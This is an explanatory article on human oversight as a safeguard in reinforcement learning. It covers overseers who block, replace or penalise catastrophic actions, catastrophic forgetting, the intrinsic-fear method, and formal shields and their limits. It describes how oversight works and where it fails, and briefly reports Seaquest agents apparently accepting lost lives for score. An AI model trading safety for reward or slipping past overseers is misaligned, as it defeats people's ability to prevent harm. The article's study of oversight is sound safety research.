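# Human intervention as a safeguard against catastrophic states in reinforcement learning

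## What is a catastrophic state, and what can a human in the loop do about it?

Human intervention in reinforcement learning is a safety method in which a person watches a program that learns by trial and error and stops its dangerous actions before they take effect. Such a program learns which actions are bad by taking them, and some actions are too harmful to allow even once. Researchers tried this method on Atari video games in 2017 and have since extended it to robots and to software agents that operate computers.

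### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make decisions in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an *agent*, the program that learns, interacting with an *environment*, which is whatever the agent acts on, such as a video game or a road. At each step the agent receives the current *state*, a description of the situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase reward over time.

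The agent maximises the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes earlier rewards count for more. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything that affects what happens next, such as a car's speed as well as its position.

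The agent starts without the transition function or the reward function, so it has to *explore*, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common rule is to take a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise take the action that looks best. Under this rule, the agent keeps trying every action in every state it visits, including dangerous ones.

A *model-free* agent does not try to learn how the environment works. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), it looks for the best policy purely by trial and error. A *model-based* agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and can use those predictions to plan. Model-free methods may need a very large number of steps to find a good policy, which is expensive when the steps take place in the real world.

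### Catastrophic and merely poor

A reward function ranks outcomes but forbids none of them. For most tasks that is enough, since a bad outcome during training lowers the reward slightly and helps improve the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it is not enough when violations of a safety requirement are rare but catastrophic, and that such violations may be unacceptable during training as well as afterwards. A robot may quickly learn an excellent policy by crashing repeatedly, but its owners would still reject the method.

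A *catastrophic state* is a state so harmful that the agent must not visit it at all, even during training. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) use a weaker definition in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, requiring only that a good policy visit such states rarely or never. In their experiments on Atari games, a catastrophe is the loss of a life, which has no consequences outside the game.

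Other work applies the word to actions. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines a *catastrophic action* as one that the human *overseer*, the person who watches the agent and can stop it, considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car learning to drive, this includes hitting a pedestrian but excludes merely poor actions such as driving slowly. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a catastrophic action as orders of magnitude worse than an ordinary mistake.

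If the overseer judges what counts as a catastrophe, nobody has to define it in advance. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on updating a trained policy without making it unsafe, instead gives a formula. It divides all states into safe and unsafe ones, and labels an action unsafe if there is any chance, however small, that the next state will be unsafe. This definition is exact and deliberately conservative, but it would be hard to apply on a real road, where almost every manoeuvre carries some tiny chance of a collision and almost every action would therefore count as unsafe. A human overseer tolerates small risks without specifying how small, which is more practical but much vaguer.

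A *danger state* is a state from which a catastrophic state is only a few steps away. Lipton and colleagues fix a number of steps and count every state within that distance of a catastrophe. The idea makes sense because physical environments change gradually. In their example, a parked car is not underwater one second later. They also assume that a good policy rarely enters danger states, which is true for many tasks but not all. A competent driver, for instance, regularly passes within a metre or two of pedestrians. In such tasks, an overseer who kept the agent out of every danger state would keep it from doing its job.

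### Slow cars and fast cars

How early the overseer has to act depends on the kind of catastrophe. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car heading for an obstacle. If the car is moving very slowly, it can brake at the last second and stop short. This catastrophe is *locally avoidable*, because the driver can avert it by changing only the action just before it. If the car is moving fast, its momentum carries it into the obstacle whatever the driver does at the last second. This catastrophe is *non-local*, because the decisive mistake was failing to brake earlier.

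*SafeAdapt* makes the difference precise by defining, for each state, the set of actions that guarantee the next state will be safe. One step before the obstacle, the slow car's set still contains "brake", while the fast car's set is empty. To save the fast car, an overseer has to treat that state as lost, along with any earlier state from which every action leads to a lost state, and work backwards until some action still offers a way out. The obstacle and the damage may be the same for both cars, but the overseer has to look more steps ahead for the fast one.

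Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, built both cases into a simulated task. A puck has to reach a target on a flat surface without entering a black area in the middle, and its top speed is 0.025 units per step. In one version, the puck can change its speed by up to 0.025 in a single step, so it can stop at once. In the other, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs thirteen steps to stop from top speed. Xu and colleagues compare this to a car's braking distance.

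To prevent a locally avoidable catastrophe, the overseer only has to recognise that it is imminent and supply an action that averts it, which Saunders and colleagues point out takes no skill at the task itself. Preventing a non-local catastrophe does take skill. In Pong, a video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, it is often impossible to rescue a point just before losing it, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer would therefore have to be good at Pong to prevent lost points. Saunders and colleagues chose only locally avoidable catastrophes for their experiments, and they expected human blocking to be more useful for those.

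### Between the agent and the environment

The overseer's power comes from a position in the middle. Every action the agent proposes passes through the overseer before it reaches the environment, and every state and reward passes through on the way back. In Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), the scheme of Saunders and colleagues in which a trained classifier later takes over from the person, the overseer looks at the current state and the proposed action at each step. If the action is acceptable, it goes through unchanged. If it is catastrophic, the overseer can do three things:

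- *Block* the action, so that it never reaches the environment.
- *Replace* it with a safe action, which the environment carries out in its stead.
- *Penalise* the agent, by sending back a large negative reward in place of the one the environment returned.

Replacing a blocked action matters because many environments keep changing even when the agent does nothing. A car, for example, keeps rolling without instructions. In their Pong experiment, Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as the paddle coming near the bottom of the screen, and the substitute action was always "up". In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and the substitute was the agent's proposed action without the shot.

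The penalty pushes the policy away from the blocked action. Without it, the overseer would replace "down" with "up" and send back the ordinary reward. If "up" turned out well, the learning algorithm would credit the result to "down", because the agent has a record only of its own proposal. The agent would then propose "down" more often.

Abel and colleagues illustrate blocking and penalty with a small grid of cells that contains pits of lava. The agent moves one cell at a time and receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −200 for stepping into lava, and 0 for entering any other cell. Each cell has a two-digit name that gives its column, then its row. From cell 34, the agent proposes to move down to 33, which is harmless, and the overseer allows the move. From 33, it proposes to move right to 43, which is lava. The overseer sends nothing to the environment and tells the agent that it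 is still in cell 33 and that its reward was −200 or less. The overseer doesn't need to supply a replacement action, because the grid doesn't change until the agent proposes another move.

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, illustrates the effect on learning. It keeps an estimate of long-run reward for every pair of state and action, and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result. If all estimates start at 0 and each update goes a tenth of the way, then after one blocked attempt with a reward of −200, the estimate for moving right from cell 33 drops to −20, while the estimates for the other moves from that cell are still 0. The agent will now move right only when its exploration rule picks a random action. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, that happens on average once in forty visits. The block has to stay in place because the agent still makes these occasional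 attempts.

The agent receives no signal that someone intervened. The step right from 33 looks to it like a step into a wall with a 200-point penalty, and it never experiences the lava. Abel and colleagues tested whether such artificial experiences harm learning in Catcher, a simplified relative of Pong, by declaring it catastrophic for the paddle to exceed a speed limit. Over 16 trials, the protected agents showed no sign of harm to their learning. Unprotected agents came close to them in average performance after 400,000 actions, but by then their total returns were about five times worse. The test was easy because a single number was enough to tell a catastrophic action from a safe one, and a short program that checked the speed did the blocking without a person.

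An overseer can often recognize catastrophic actions with only a rough idea of the task, because catastrophes are so much worse than ordinary mistakes. Abel and colleagues consider an overseer whose estimate of each action's long-run value is off by at most some amount β, and who blocks every action that looks more than 2β worse than the best one available. This overseer never blocks the best action, because errors of at most β in two estimates cannot make it look more than 2β worse than another. Any action the overseer allows is at most 4β worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state this bound for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers one action at a time, and the losses can add up over many steps. In the lava grid, where the most an agent can earn is 1 and entering lava carries a penalty of 200, an overseer could misjudge every value by 40 points and still block each step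 into lava.

### A safeguard outside the agent

The overseer needs no access to the agent's inner workings, which Abel and colleagues treat as a black box. It handles only the states, actions and rewards that every reinforcement-learning agent exchanges with its environment. Saunders and colleagues note that the same arrangement works for Q-learning, for methods that adjust the policy directly, and for model-based agents. More importantly, the protection does not depend on what the agent has learned. It is as strong on the first step, when the policy is close to random, as on the millionth, and it holds even if the agent has forgotten an earlier penalty. A licensed driver sitting beside a learner provides the same kind of protection. In robotics, *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper on reducing falls while robots train, still lists human supervision and emergency stops among the requirements for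 complete safety.

The drawback of this generality is that an agent not designed with an overseer in mind cannot ask for help where it is most uncertain, and the overseer, who does not know how the agent explores, cannot tailor advice to it. The protection is also limited by the overseer's attention and speed.

An overseer makes a *miss*, or false negative, by letting a catastrophic action through, and a *false alarm*, or false positive, by blocking a safe one. In the lava grid, letting the agent step from 33 to 43 would be a miss, and stopping it from moving down from 34 to 33 would be a false alarm. A false alarm penalizes the agent for a harmless move, so the agent learns to avoid that move. If the move lies on the only route to the goal, the agent may never get there. An overseer who blocked every action would have no misses, but the agent would learn nothing.

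Saunders and colleagues aimed for an extremely low rate of misses and accepted extra false alarms, because a false alarm only reduces performance and the overseer can correct it later, while a miss allows a catastrophe. Even a low miss rate may not be low enough when an agent explores for a long time. An overseer who catches 999 of every 1,000 catastrophic actions will let through about ten in 10,000 attempts.

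## Why does an agent not learn to avoid catastrophes on its own?

A large penalty for catastrophes doesn't make the overseer unnecessary, because the agent still has to learn to avoid them by trial and error. If the penalty is more than the agent could ever earn back, the policy with the highest reward avoids catastrophes, but the agent has to find that policy first. A model-free agent without prior knowledge learns that an action is catastrophic only by taking it or a similar one. An agent that relies on a neural network may also later forget what it learned and cause the catastrophe again.

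### The first visit

Before the Q-learning agent in the lava grid first tries to step into the lava, its estimate for that step is 0, the same as for every other move. The agent would be equally likely to take the step whether the penalty were 200 or 200 million, because it learns about a penalty only by receiving it. Saunders and colleagues conclude that an agent that is penalized but never blocked cannot achieve zero catastrophes, although its rate of catastrophes could in principle fall quickly.

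One catastrophe may also not be enough for an agent to learn from. In the grid, the agent kept a separate estimate for each move, so after a single attempt it rated the move below all the others. Agents with neural networks learn through many small adjustments. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders expects that a car learning this way would have to run people over many times before it learned not to.

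Neural networks generalise, so the agent doesn't need a new catastrophe for every situation. A car that has learned from hitting one pedestrian may well brake for another, but it will probably have learned nothing about icy bridges. The agent needs at least one catastrophe of each kind to learn to avoid that kind, and what counts as a kind depends on which situations its network generalises between.

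The argument applies only to a model-free agent with no prior knowledge, so it doesn't cover an agent that starts with knowledge from a simulator or from human demonstrations. It also doesn't cover a model-based agent, which could explore only safe regions, learn how the environment works, and predict which untried actions would be catastrophic. Saunders and colleagues compare this to chemists, who know to avoid certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. Chemists can do this because their theories hold beyond the cases they have observed, and the agent's model would have to be similarly reliable about states it has never visited.

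*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a similar result without assuming that the agent is model-free. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, roughly, its behaviour eventually becomes as good as the best possible in whatever environment it is in. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never be sure that a neglected action wouldn't lead to something better. Every conceivable event therefore eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitated. An agent therefore cannot have both a guarantee of asymptotic optimality and permanent safety. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment earns close to the maximum reward forever.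 It does not predict what practical agents will do, since they explore much less and have no such guarantee.

### Why a learned lesson fades

An agent that stores its estimates in a table doesn't forget, because changing one entry doesn't change the others. But a table needs an entry for every state, which is impossible when the state is an image or a continuous measurement. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) instead uses a neural network that takes in a state and outputs an estimate of long-run reward for each action. All the estimates depend on the same *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so training on one state also changes the estimates for others.

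Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, write this side effect as a formula. Suppose the network has just trained on the input xₜ. Its output f(x) for some other input x then changes by approximately

−α · L′ · ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(xₜ)⟩

Here α is the learning rate and L′ is the slope of the error at xₜ, which is large when the prediction there is badly wrong. The last factor measures how far the two outputs depend on the same weights. If it were zero for every other input, the network would forget nothing, but it also couldn't generalise. Ideally, it would be close to zero only for inputs very different from xₜ. Lan and colleagues tested this by taking a network that had learned a sine curve and correcting its output at a single point. With a standard network, the correction changed the whole curve.

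*Catastrophic forgetting* is a neural network's loss of what it learned about situations that no longer appear in its training data. A car's network uses the same weights across situations, which helps it generalise from one pedestrian to another. But training on empty roads changes those weights, which can erase what the network learned about pedestrians. "Catastrophic" here describes how drastic the loss is and does not refer to catastrophic states.

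A reinforcement learning agent that learns to avoid catastrophes can later forget to, because its success removes them from its training data. A DQN stores its experiences in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, it stops adding examples of it, and a buffer of limited size eventually discards the old ones. Lipton and colleagues point out that nothing then stops the policy from drifting back toward the catastrophe. Keeping every experience doesn't solve the problem, because catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the data. If an agent has 100 catastrophes early on and then 10 million safe steps, a training batch of 32 random experiences will include a catastrophe about once in 3,000 batches.

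Lipton and colleagues call this reinforcement learning's "Sisyphean curse", after the figure in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill forever. Forgetting is a separate problem from having to cause a catastrophe in order to learn about it. An agent that stores what it learns in a table has to cause each catastrophe at least once but then remembers it, whereas an agent whose overseer blocks and penalises every catastrophic action can learn to avoid catastrophes without causing any but may still forget. When Saunders and colleagues trained Pong agents under an overseer and then stopped the blocking, the agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, which the researchers attribute to forgetting.

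### Adventure Seeker

Lipton and colleagues designed a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The state is the player's position, a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75. The player can move left or right by 0.01, and the environment adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward at each step equals the position, so the player earns more reward higher on the hill. The catastrophe is falling off the hill, which happens if the position goes above 1 or below 0 and ends the episode.

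The solution is to move right when below a single threshold and left when above it. A DQN quickly learns a good policy and stops falling. But as training continues, it ends up moving right everywhere, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about fifty steps.

Lipton and colleagues blame the shape of the reward function. The reward increases with height everywhere on the hill, and the agent learns not to go too far right only by falling. While it behaves well it doesn't fall, so its recent data contain only steps on which being further right brought more reward. As the old falls lose their influence, the network comes to assign a higher value to moving right, even at the edge. The agent falls, learns to turn back again, and later repeats the mistake.

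The problem appears even without such a temptation. In Cart-Pole, a standard test task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. It receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen, so it gains nothing by approaching danger. A perfect policy would never drop the pole, yet Lipton and colleagues found that a DQN settles into a constant rate of failures that continues for as long as it trains.

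### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second neural network called the *fear model*, F. It takes in a state and estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps, which they call the *fear radius*.

The fear model learns from two stores of past states. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the states within the fear radius of the end go into a *danger buffer*, and the earlier states go into a *safe buffer*. With a fear radius of 5, an episode in which the player falls on step 60 adds the last 5 states to the danger buffer and the first 55 to the safe buffer. Half of each training batch for the fear model comes from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labeled 0. Danger states therefore make up half of the fear model's training no matter how rare they have become in the agent's experience.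 Catastrophes are infrequent, so the danger buffer can keep all of its contents. Xu and colleagues later countered forgetting in a similar way, by splitting their agent's replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts.

The agent uses the fear model's output as a penalty. An ordinary DQN moves its estimate for an action towards a target, the reward r plus the best estimate available in the next state s′. Intrinsic fear subtracts a further term:

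target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues leave out the discount factor γ in this formula. If the next state is terminal, the target is r − λ. They raise λ gradually from zero at the start of training because they found that this makes training with large values more stable.

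For example, suppose a player is at position 0.96 in Adventure Seeker, where λ is 40. Suppose also that the current estimates for both moves and the best estimate in either next state are all 30, and that F is 0.5 at position 0.97 and 0.1 at 0.95. We ignore the noise and assume that each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its target, as in the lava grid.

| Move | Next position | Target without fear | Target with fear | New estimate with fear |
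|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.97 | 30.96 | 10.96 | 28.10 |
| Left | 0.95 | 30.96 | 26.96 | 29.70 |

The agent now prefers left because of fear, without which both estimates would rise to 30.10 and it would have no reason to turn back. It receives this warning whenever it comes near the edge, without having to fall, so it no longer needs a new catastrophe to remember the danger.

The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to act on the warning. With a short radius in Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed many times. On the bad runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves before a failure. By then the agent could no longer save the pole, which makes these failures non-local catastrophes at that range. Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20.

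### What the theorems guarantee

A penalty for danger could make the agent too timid to do its job. Theorem 1 limits how much reward the agent can lose this way. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy for the original task visits danger states with probability at most ε. Then a policy that is optimal with the fear penalty earns an average reward, measured without the penalty, at most λε below the best possible.

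The policy that is optimal without the penalty visits danger states with probability at most ε and receives a penalty of at most λ there, so penalties lower its average reward by at most λε. The policy that is optimal with the penalty must have an average reward after penalties at least that high. Removing its penalties can only raise its reward, so its average original reward is at most λε below the best possible.

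The guarantee depends heavily on ε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 2, which is useless because the average reward can never exceed 1. With λ = 40, the bound is informative only if the best policy spends less than one step in forty in danger states. This is hard to achieve in Adventure Seeker, where the reward keeps rising up to the edge, and the driver who regularly passes close to pedestrians does not achieve it.

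Theorem 2 deals with errors in the fear model. If the agent uses the same discount factor throughout, the average loss caused by an imperfect fear model is at most proportional to

λ · (VC + log(1/δ)) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of examples, and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the type of model is. The loss shrinks as examples accumulate, but the proof contains a constant of 3,200. For λ = 40 and a VC dimension of 1,000, the bound falls below 1 only after more than 128 million examples. There is also the problem of *distribution shift*, a change in the situations a model meets compared with those in its training data. As the agent's policy changes, it visits different states from the ones that trained the fear model, and Lipton and colleagues add a further term to the bound in their appendix to account for this.

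Both theorems are about lost reward. Neither limits the number of catastrophes.

### Results, and why they fall short of zero

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, while the ordinary DQN kept falling. Lipton and colleagues also tried training the DQN more often on stored catastrophes, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needs to learn about the danger zone as well as the catastrophe.

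They then tested three Atari games, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5:

- In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must avoid hitting them, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often.
- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN scored nothing in several thousand episodes, while agents with intrinsic fear improved rapidly.
- In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher but died about as often as the ordinary ones.

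The Freeway result is little evidence about forgetting, since the ordinary agent never learned the task. That agent received points only for a complete crossing, whereas the fear penalty gave feedback much earlier. The Seaquest result is more worrying because, as Lipton and colleagues suggest, the agents may have found a region where they score more by losing lives. A fear penalty is one term in a sum, so enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it, but an overseer who blocks the action prevents the agent from making that trade.

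Intrinsic fear addresses forgetting but not the first-visit problem, so even where it works best, it cannot bring the number of catastrophes to zero. The danger buffer starts empty and fills only after a catastrophe, so until then the fear model has no examples of danger to learn from. Lipton and colleagues say the prior knowledge their method needs is the ability to recognise catastrophes after the fact. This is a modest requirement because it allows the catastrophes to happen. A few catastrophes are acceptable in a video game, but if each one killed a pedestrian, nobody would let training continue past the first.

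More recent methods vary the idea. Sanchez, Sahin and Ororbia (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, use a network with an added memory to generate a fear signal that deters the agent from states that would end the episode. Changing the threshold at which the signal becomes active produces a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores unsafe states in a memory and penalises the agent for entering similar ones. This memory also starts with states in which the agent has already violated a safety constraint, but unlike the danger buffer, it holds samples from the policy's most recent round of training, so dangers that the agent has stopped meeting may drop out.

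*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses the trade-off seen in Seaquest. It limits the fear a driving policy may accumulate and adds a penalty large enough that any drive that ends in a safety violation scores worse than one that stays safe. This guarantee assumes a finite time horizon and covers only how the agent ranks outcomes, so the agent must still predict correctly which actions lead to a violation.

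### Does forgetting persist?

Forgetting remains common in deep reinforcement learning, although large replay buffers often hide it. Lan and colleagues trained DQNs on four small tasks with buffers of 32 to 10,000 experiences. The performance of ordinary networks dropped sharply as the buffer shrank. Their own networks, which use a bell-shaped function to make each unit respond only to a narrow range of inputs, kept performing well with small buffers. These networks also scored higher than ordinary ones on ten Atari games with a buffer of one million. However, the function needs careful tuning, and the experiments measured reward, not how often agents returned to a particular catastrophe.

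*NFQ2.0* (2025) revisited Cart-Pole with an updated version of an early neural Q-learning method, and in all five runs the policy eventually became noticeably worse, after about 200 episodes. The paper likens the decline to overfitting and does not establish that forgetting caused it. Some policies that looked bad during training did about as well as neighbouring policies in additional tests.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, suggest that forgetting may be hard to eliminate. They test for it by training a learner on data drawn from its own predictions. Such data contain nothing new, so if the learner's predictions change on average, it has lost information. They found some forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tried, including a DQN on Cart-Pole. They prove that a learner that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule doesn't forget, but ordinary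 neural networks don't learn that way. In several of their experiments, networks with a moderate amount of forgetting learned faster than those with very little, so reducing forgetting may slow learning.

Forgetting is most obvious when the task changes. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to park a car in a perpendicular space for 500,000 steps, then switched them to a diagonal one. Agents trained with PPO and Drama quickly became much worse at perpendicular parking. Those trained with SAC retained the skill as long as their replay buffer contained enough examples of the old task, as Lipton and colleagues' account would predict. A common remedy, *elastic weight consolidation*, discourages changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025)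 found that it reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, and that adjusting its settings made little difference.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning show a similar pattern. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to fix software bugs and stopped showing them any task that they had solved in all eight attempts. A model with about 4 billion parameters scored about 0.95 out of 1 on these retired tasks at training step 350, but only 0.85 at step 500. Part of the drop came from malformed output. A model with about 9 billion parameters lost about 0.01 or less, so larger models may retain more, although two models over 150 steps are weak evidence. The training statistics did not show these losses, because they counted every retired task as solved. An agent that has stopped causing a catastrophe is in much the same position, because its training no longer tests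 whether it would still avoid the catastrophe. *RLoop* (2025) also found that language models forget previously solved problems during reinforcement learning, eventually about as fast as they learn new ones or faster. Supervised training may cause more forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models that learned a new task from worked examples lost more of their earlier ability than models that learned it by reinforcement.

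The most direct evidence on safety comes from *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), which compared methods on simulated tasks that change over time. Methods designed for safety led to fewer or less severe safety violations than methods designed to limit forgetting, but they also led to more forgetting. In one comparison, Safe EWC, which combines both aims, had the fewest violations and the second-lowest forgetting but earned less reward.

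## Why was human intervention called the only complete safeguard?

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues wrote that having a human ready to intervene was then the only way to prevent all catastrophes in model-free reinforcement learning. Four years later, Xu and colleagues made a similar but much broader claim. There is a simple argument for the broader claim, while the narrower one depends on how well the alternatives to a human overseer work.

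### Two versions of the claim

Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent every catastrophe, which is a stricter goal than making catastrophes rare. They limited their claim about human intervention to model-free agents, since a model-based agent might one day predict catastrophes it has never caused. According to their closing discussion, safety during training requires either a human overseer or an equally reliable automated one. They held that in complex tasks in 2017, only people were dependable enough to stand between the agent and the environment, but they did not claim that a person always succeeds.

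Xu and colleagues wrote that only "external knowledge such as human oversight" can keep an agent out of catastrophic states. Human oversight is one example of external knowledge, which is anything about the task that the agent did not get from its own experience. A safety rule, a map or a recorded demonstration could also count. The claim covers both model-free and model-based agents, and the method Xu and colleagues propose is model-based.

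The broader claim is older than their paper. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) states that an agent cannot avoid undesirable situations in high-risk environments without some prior knowledge of the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues held that only external knowledge can keep an agent out of undesirable states while it explores, and proposed a safeguard that needs no person during training. Xu and colleagues cite both the shielding paper and the one by Saunders and colleagues to support their claim.

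### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors that look the same. One leads to a reward of 1, and the other leads to a pit that the agent can never leave, which counts as −200. Nothing the agent has observed so far indicates which door leads to the pit.

Let p be the probability that the agent opens the left door first. Its observations are the same wherever the pit is, so p is the same too. If the pit is on the left, the agent falls in with probability p, and if it is on the right, with probability 1 − p. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so for every learning algorithm there is a placement of the pit that makes the first choice fatal at least half the time. If the agent has to pass ten such pairs of doors, with each pit placed by a coin toss, it gets through all of them about once in 1,024 attempts.

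The agent could refuse to open either door, but it would have to know that standing still is safe, and it would never earn the reward. It could ask for help, as in some methods that *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists, but then the answer comes from outside the agent. A model-based agent could do better if it had noticed elsewhere that pits cause a draught under the door. It would still have to assume that a draught means the same thing here, which it could not safely test.

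Little outside information is needed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that it takes only a tiny bit of prior knowledge about tigers to see which of two options is safer. The information also need not come from a person or arrive during training, since a sign on the door would be enough. The argument therefore supports the claim of Xu and colleagues, but the claim of Saunders and colleagues needs the further premise that only a person can reliably supply the information in a complex task.

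### Simulators, demonstrations and rules

An agent can cause thousands of catastrophes in a simulator without harming anyone, then apply what it has learned in the real world. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (2024), an agent first practises where entering a hazardous state has no consequences. It then uses this experience to recognise where random exploration would be dangerous, and follows a safe policy there. The method assumes that the practice environment has the same dynamics as the real one.

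That assumption is hardest to meet in the most safety-critical tasks. Saunders and colleagues argue that these are tasks involving people, and that nobody can simulate people accurately for many of these tasks because people change their strategy in response to the agent. For example, pedestrians who learn that a certain car always brakes may start to step out in front of it. In Abel and colleagues' version of simulator training, a person watches the simulated agent and decides when it is ready for the real environment. After that, nobody blocks its actions, so any gap between the simulator and the world could cause a catastrophe.

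*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy a person's recorded behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that an agent could learn a baseline policy from a small set of demonstrations and then explore only close to it. This should make exploration much safer, but Saunders and colleagues note that any difference between the person's behaviour and the copy can lead to unsafe actions. If a driving policy copies correctly on 999 of every 1,000 steps, and errors occur independently, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 steps. Most errors will be harmless, but one may take the car into a situation that no demonstrator met. Further reinforcement learning can also introduce catastrophic behaviour. Saunders and colleagues therefore recommend imitation as a safe starting point for an agent that still has an overseer. Imitation also requires a demonstrator who is good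 at the task, whereas an overseer who only has to prevent locally avoidable catastrophes does not need that skill.

Hand-written rules work well for simple catastrophes. A rule that sends "up" whenever the paddle nears the bottom of the screen would have been enough for the Pong experiment, and Abel and colleagues used a similar rule in Catcher. Saunders and colleagues object that rules do not scale to complex domains with diverse accidents. To enforce "do not hit pedestrians", a programmer would need software that recognises pedestrians in camera images and predicts where they will walk. Xu and colleagues add that safety is often subjective and vague. A person overseeing a car brakes when they feel it is about to crash, without calculating the vehicle's dynamics.

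A rule that checks only the next step also cannot prevent non-local catastrophes. For those, someone has to work out in advance which states make a catastrophe unavoidable.

### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues automate that work with a *shield*, a program that blocks every action that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, however many steps later. A computer constructs the shield before training from two inputs. The first is the requirement, written in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The second is an *abstraction*, a simplified model of the environment that must include everything the real environment might do.

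The construction treats safety as a game between the environment and the system. Each turn, the environment picks any observation the abstraction permits, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if it ever violates the requirement. An algorithm finds the *winning region*, the set of situations from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions guaranteed to keep the game inside this region.

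In their worked example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. The valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The tank must neither fill up nor run dry. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 it would reach 100 and the tank would be full.

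Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, and that it blocks no more actions than it has to. The guarantee, like a human overseer's protection, does not depend on what the agent has learned. They compare the shield to a teacher who supplies safe actions only when absolutely necessary. The shield is the kind of automated overseer that Saunders and colleagues were willing to accept, and for a water tank it is probably more reliable than a person.

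The guarantee holds only if the abstraction is accurate. If a surge in pressure raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. The proof doesn't cover such cases, because the algorithm counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system. A person beside the tank could shut the valve early and accept the wear on it.

Engineers can describe a tank completely, but for a busy street they would have to describe everything pedestrians might do. If they leave something out, the shield may permit a collision, but if they include every conceivable movement, it may forbid the car from doing anything except staying parked.

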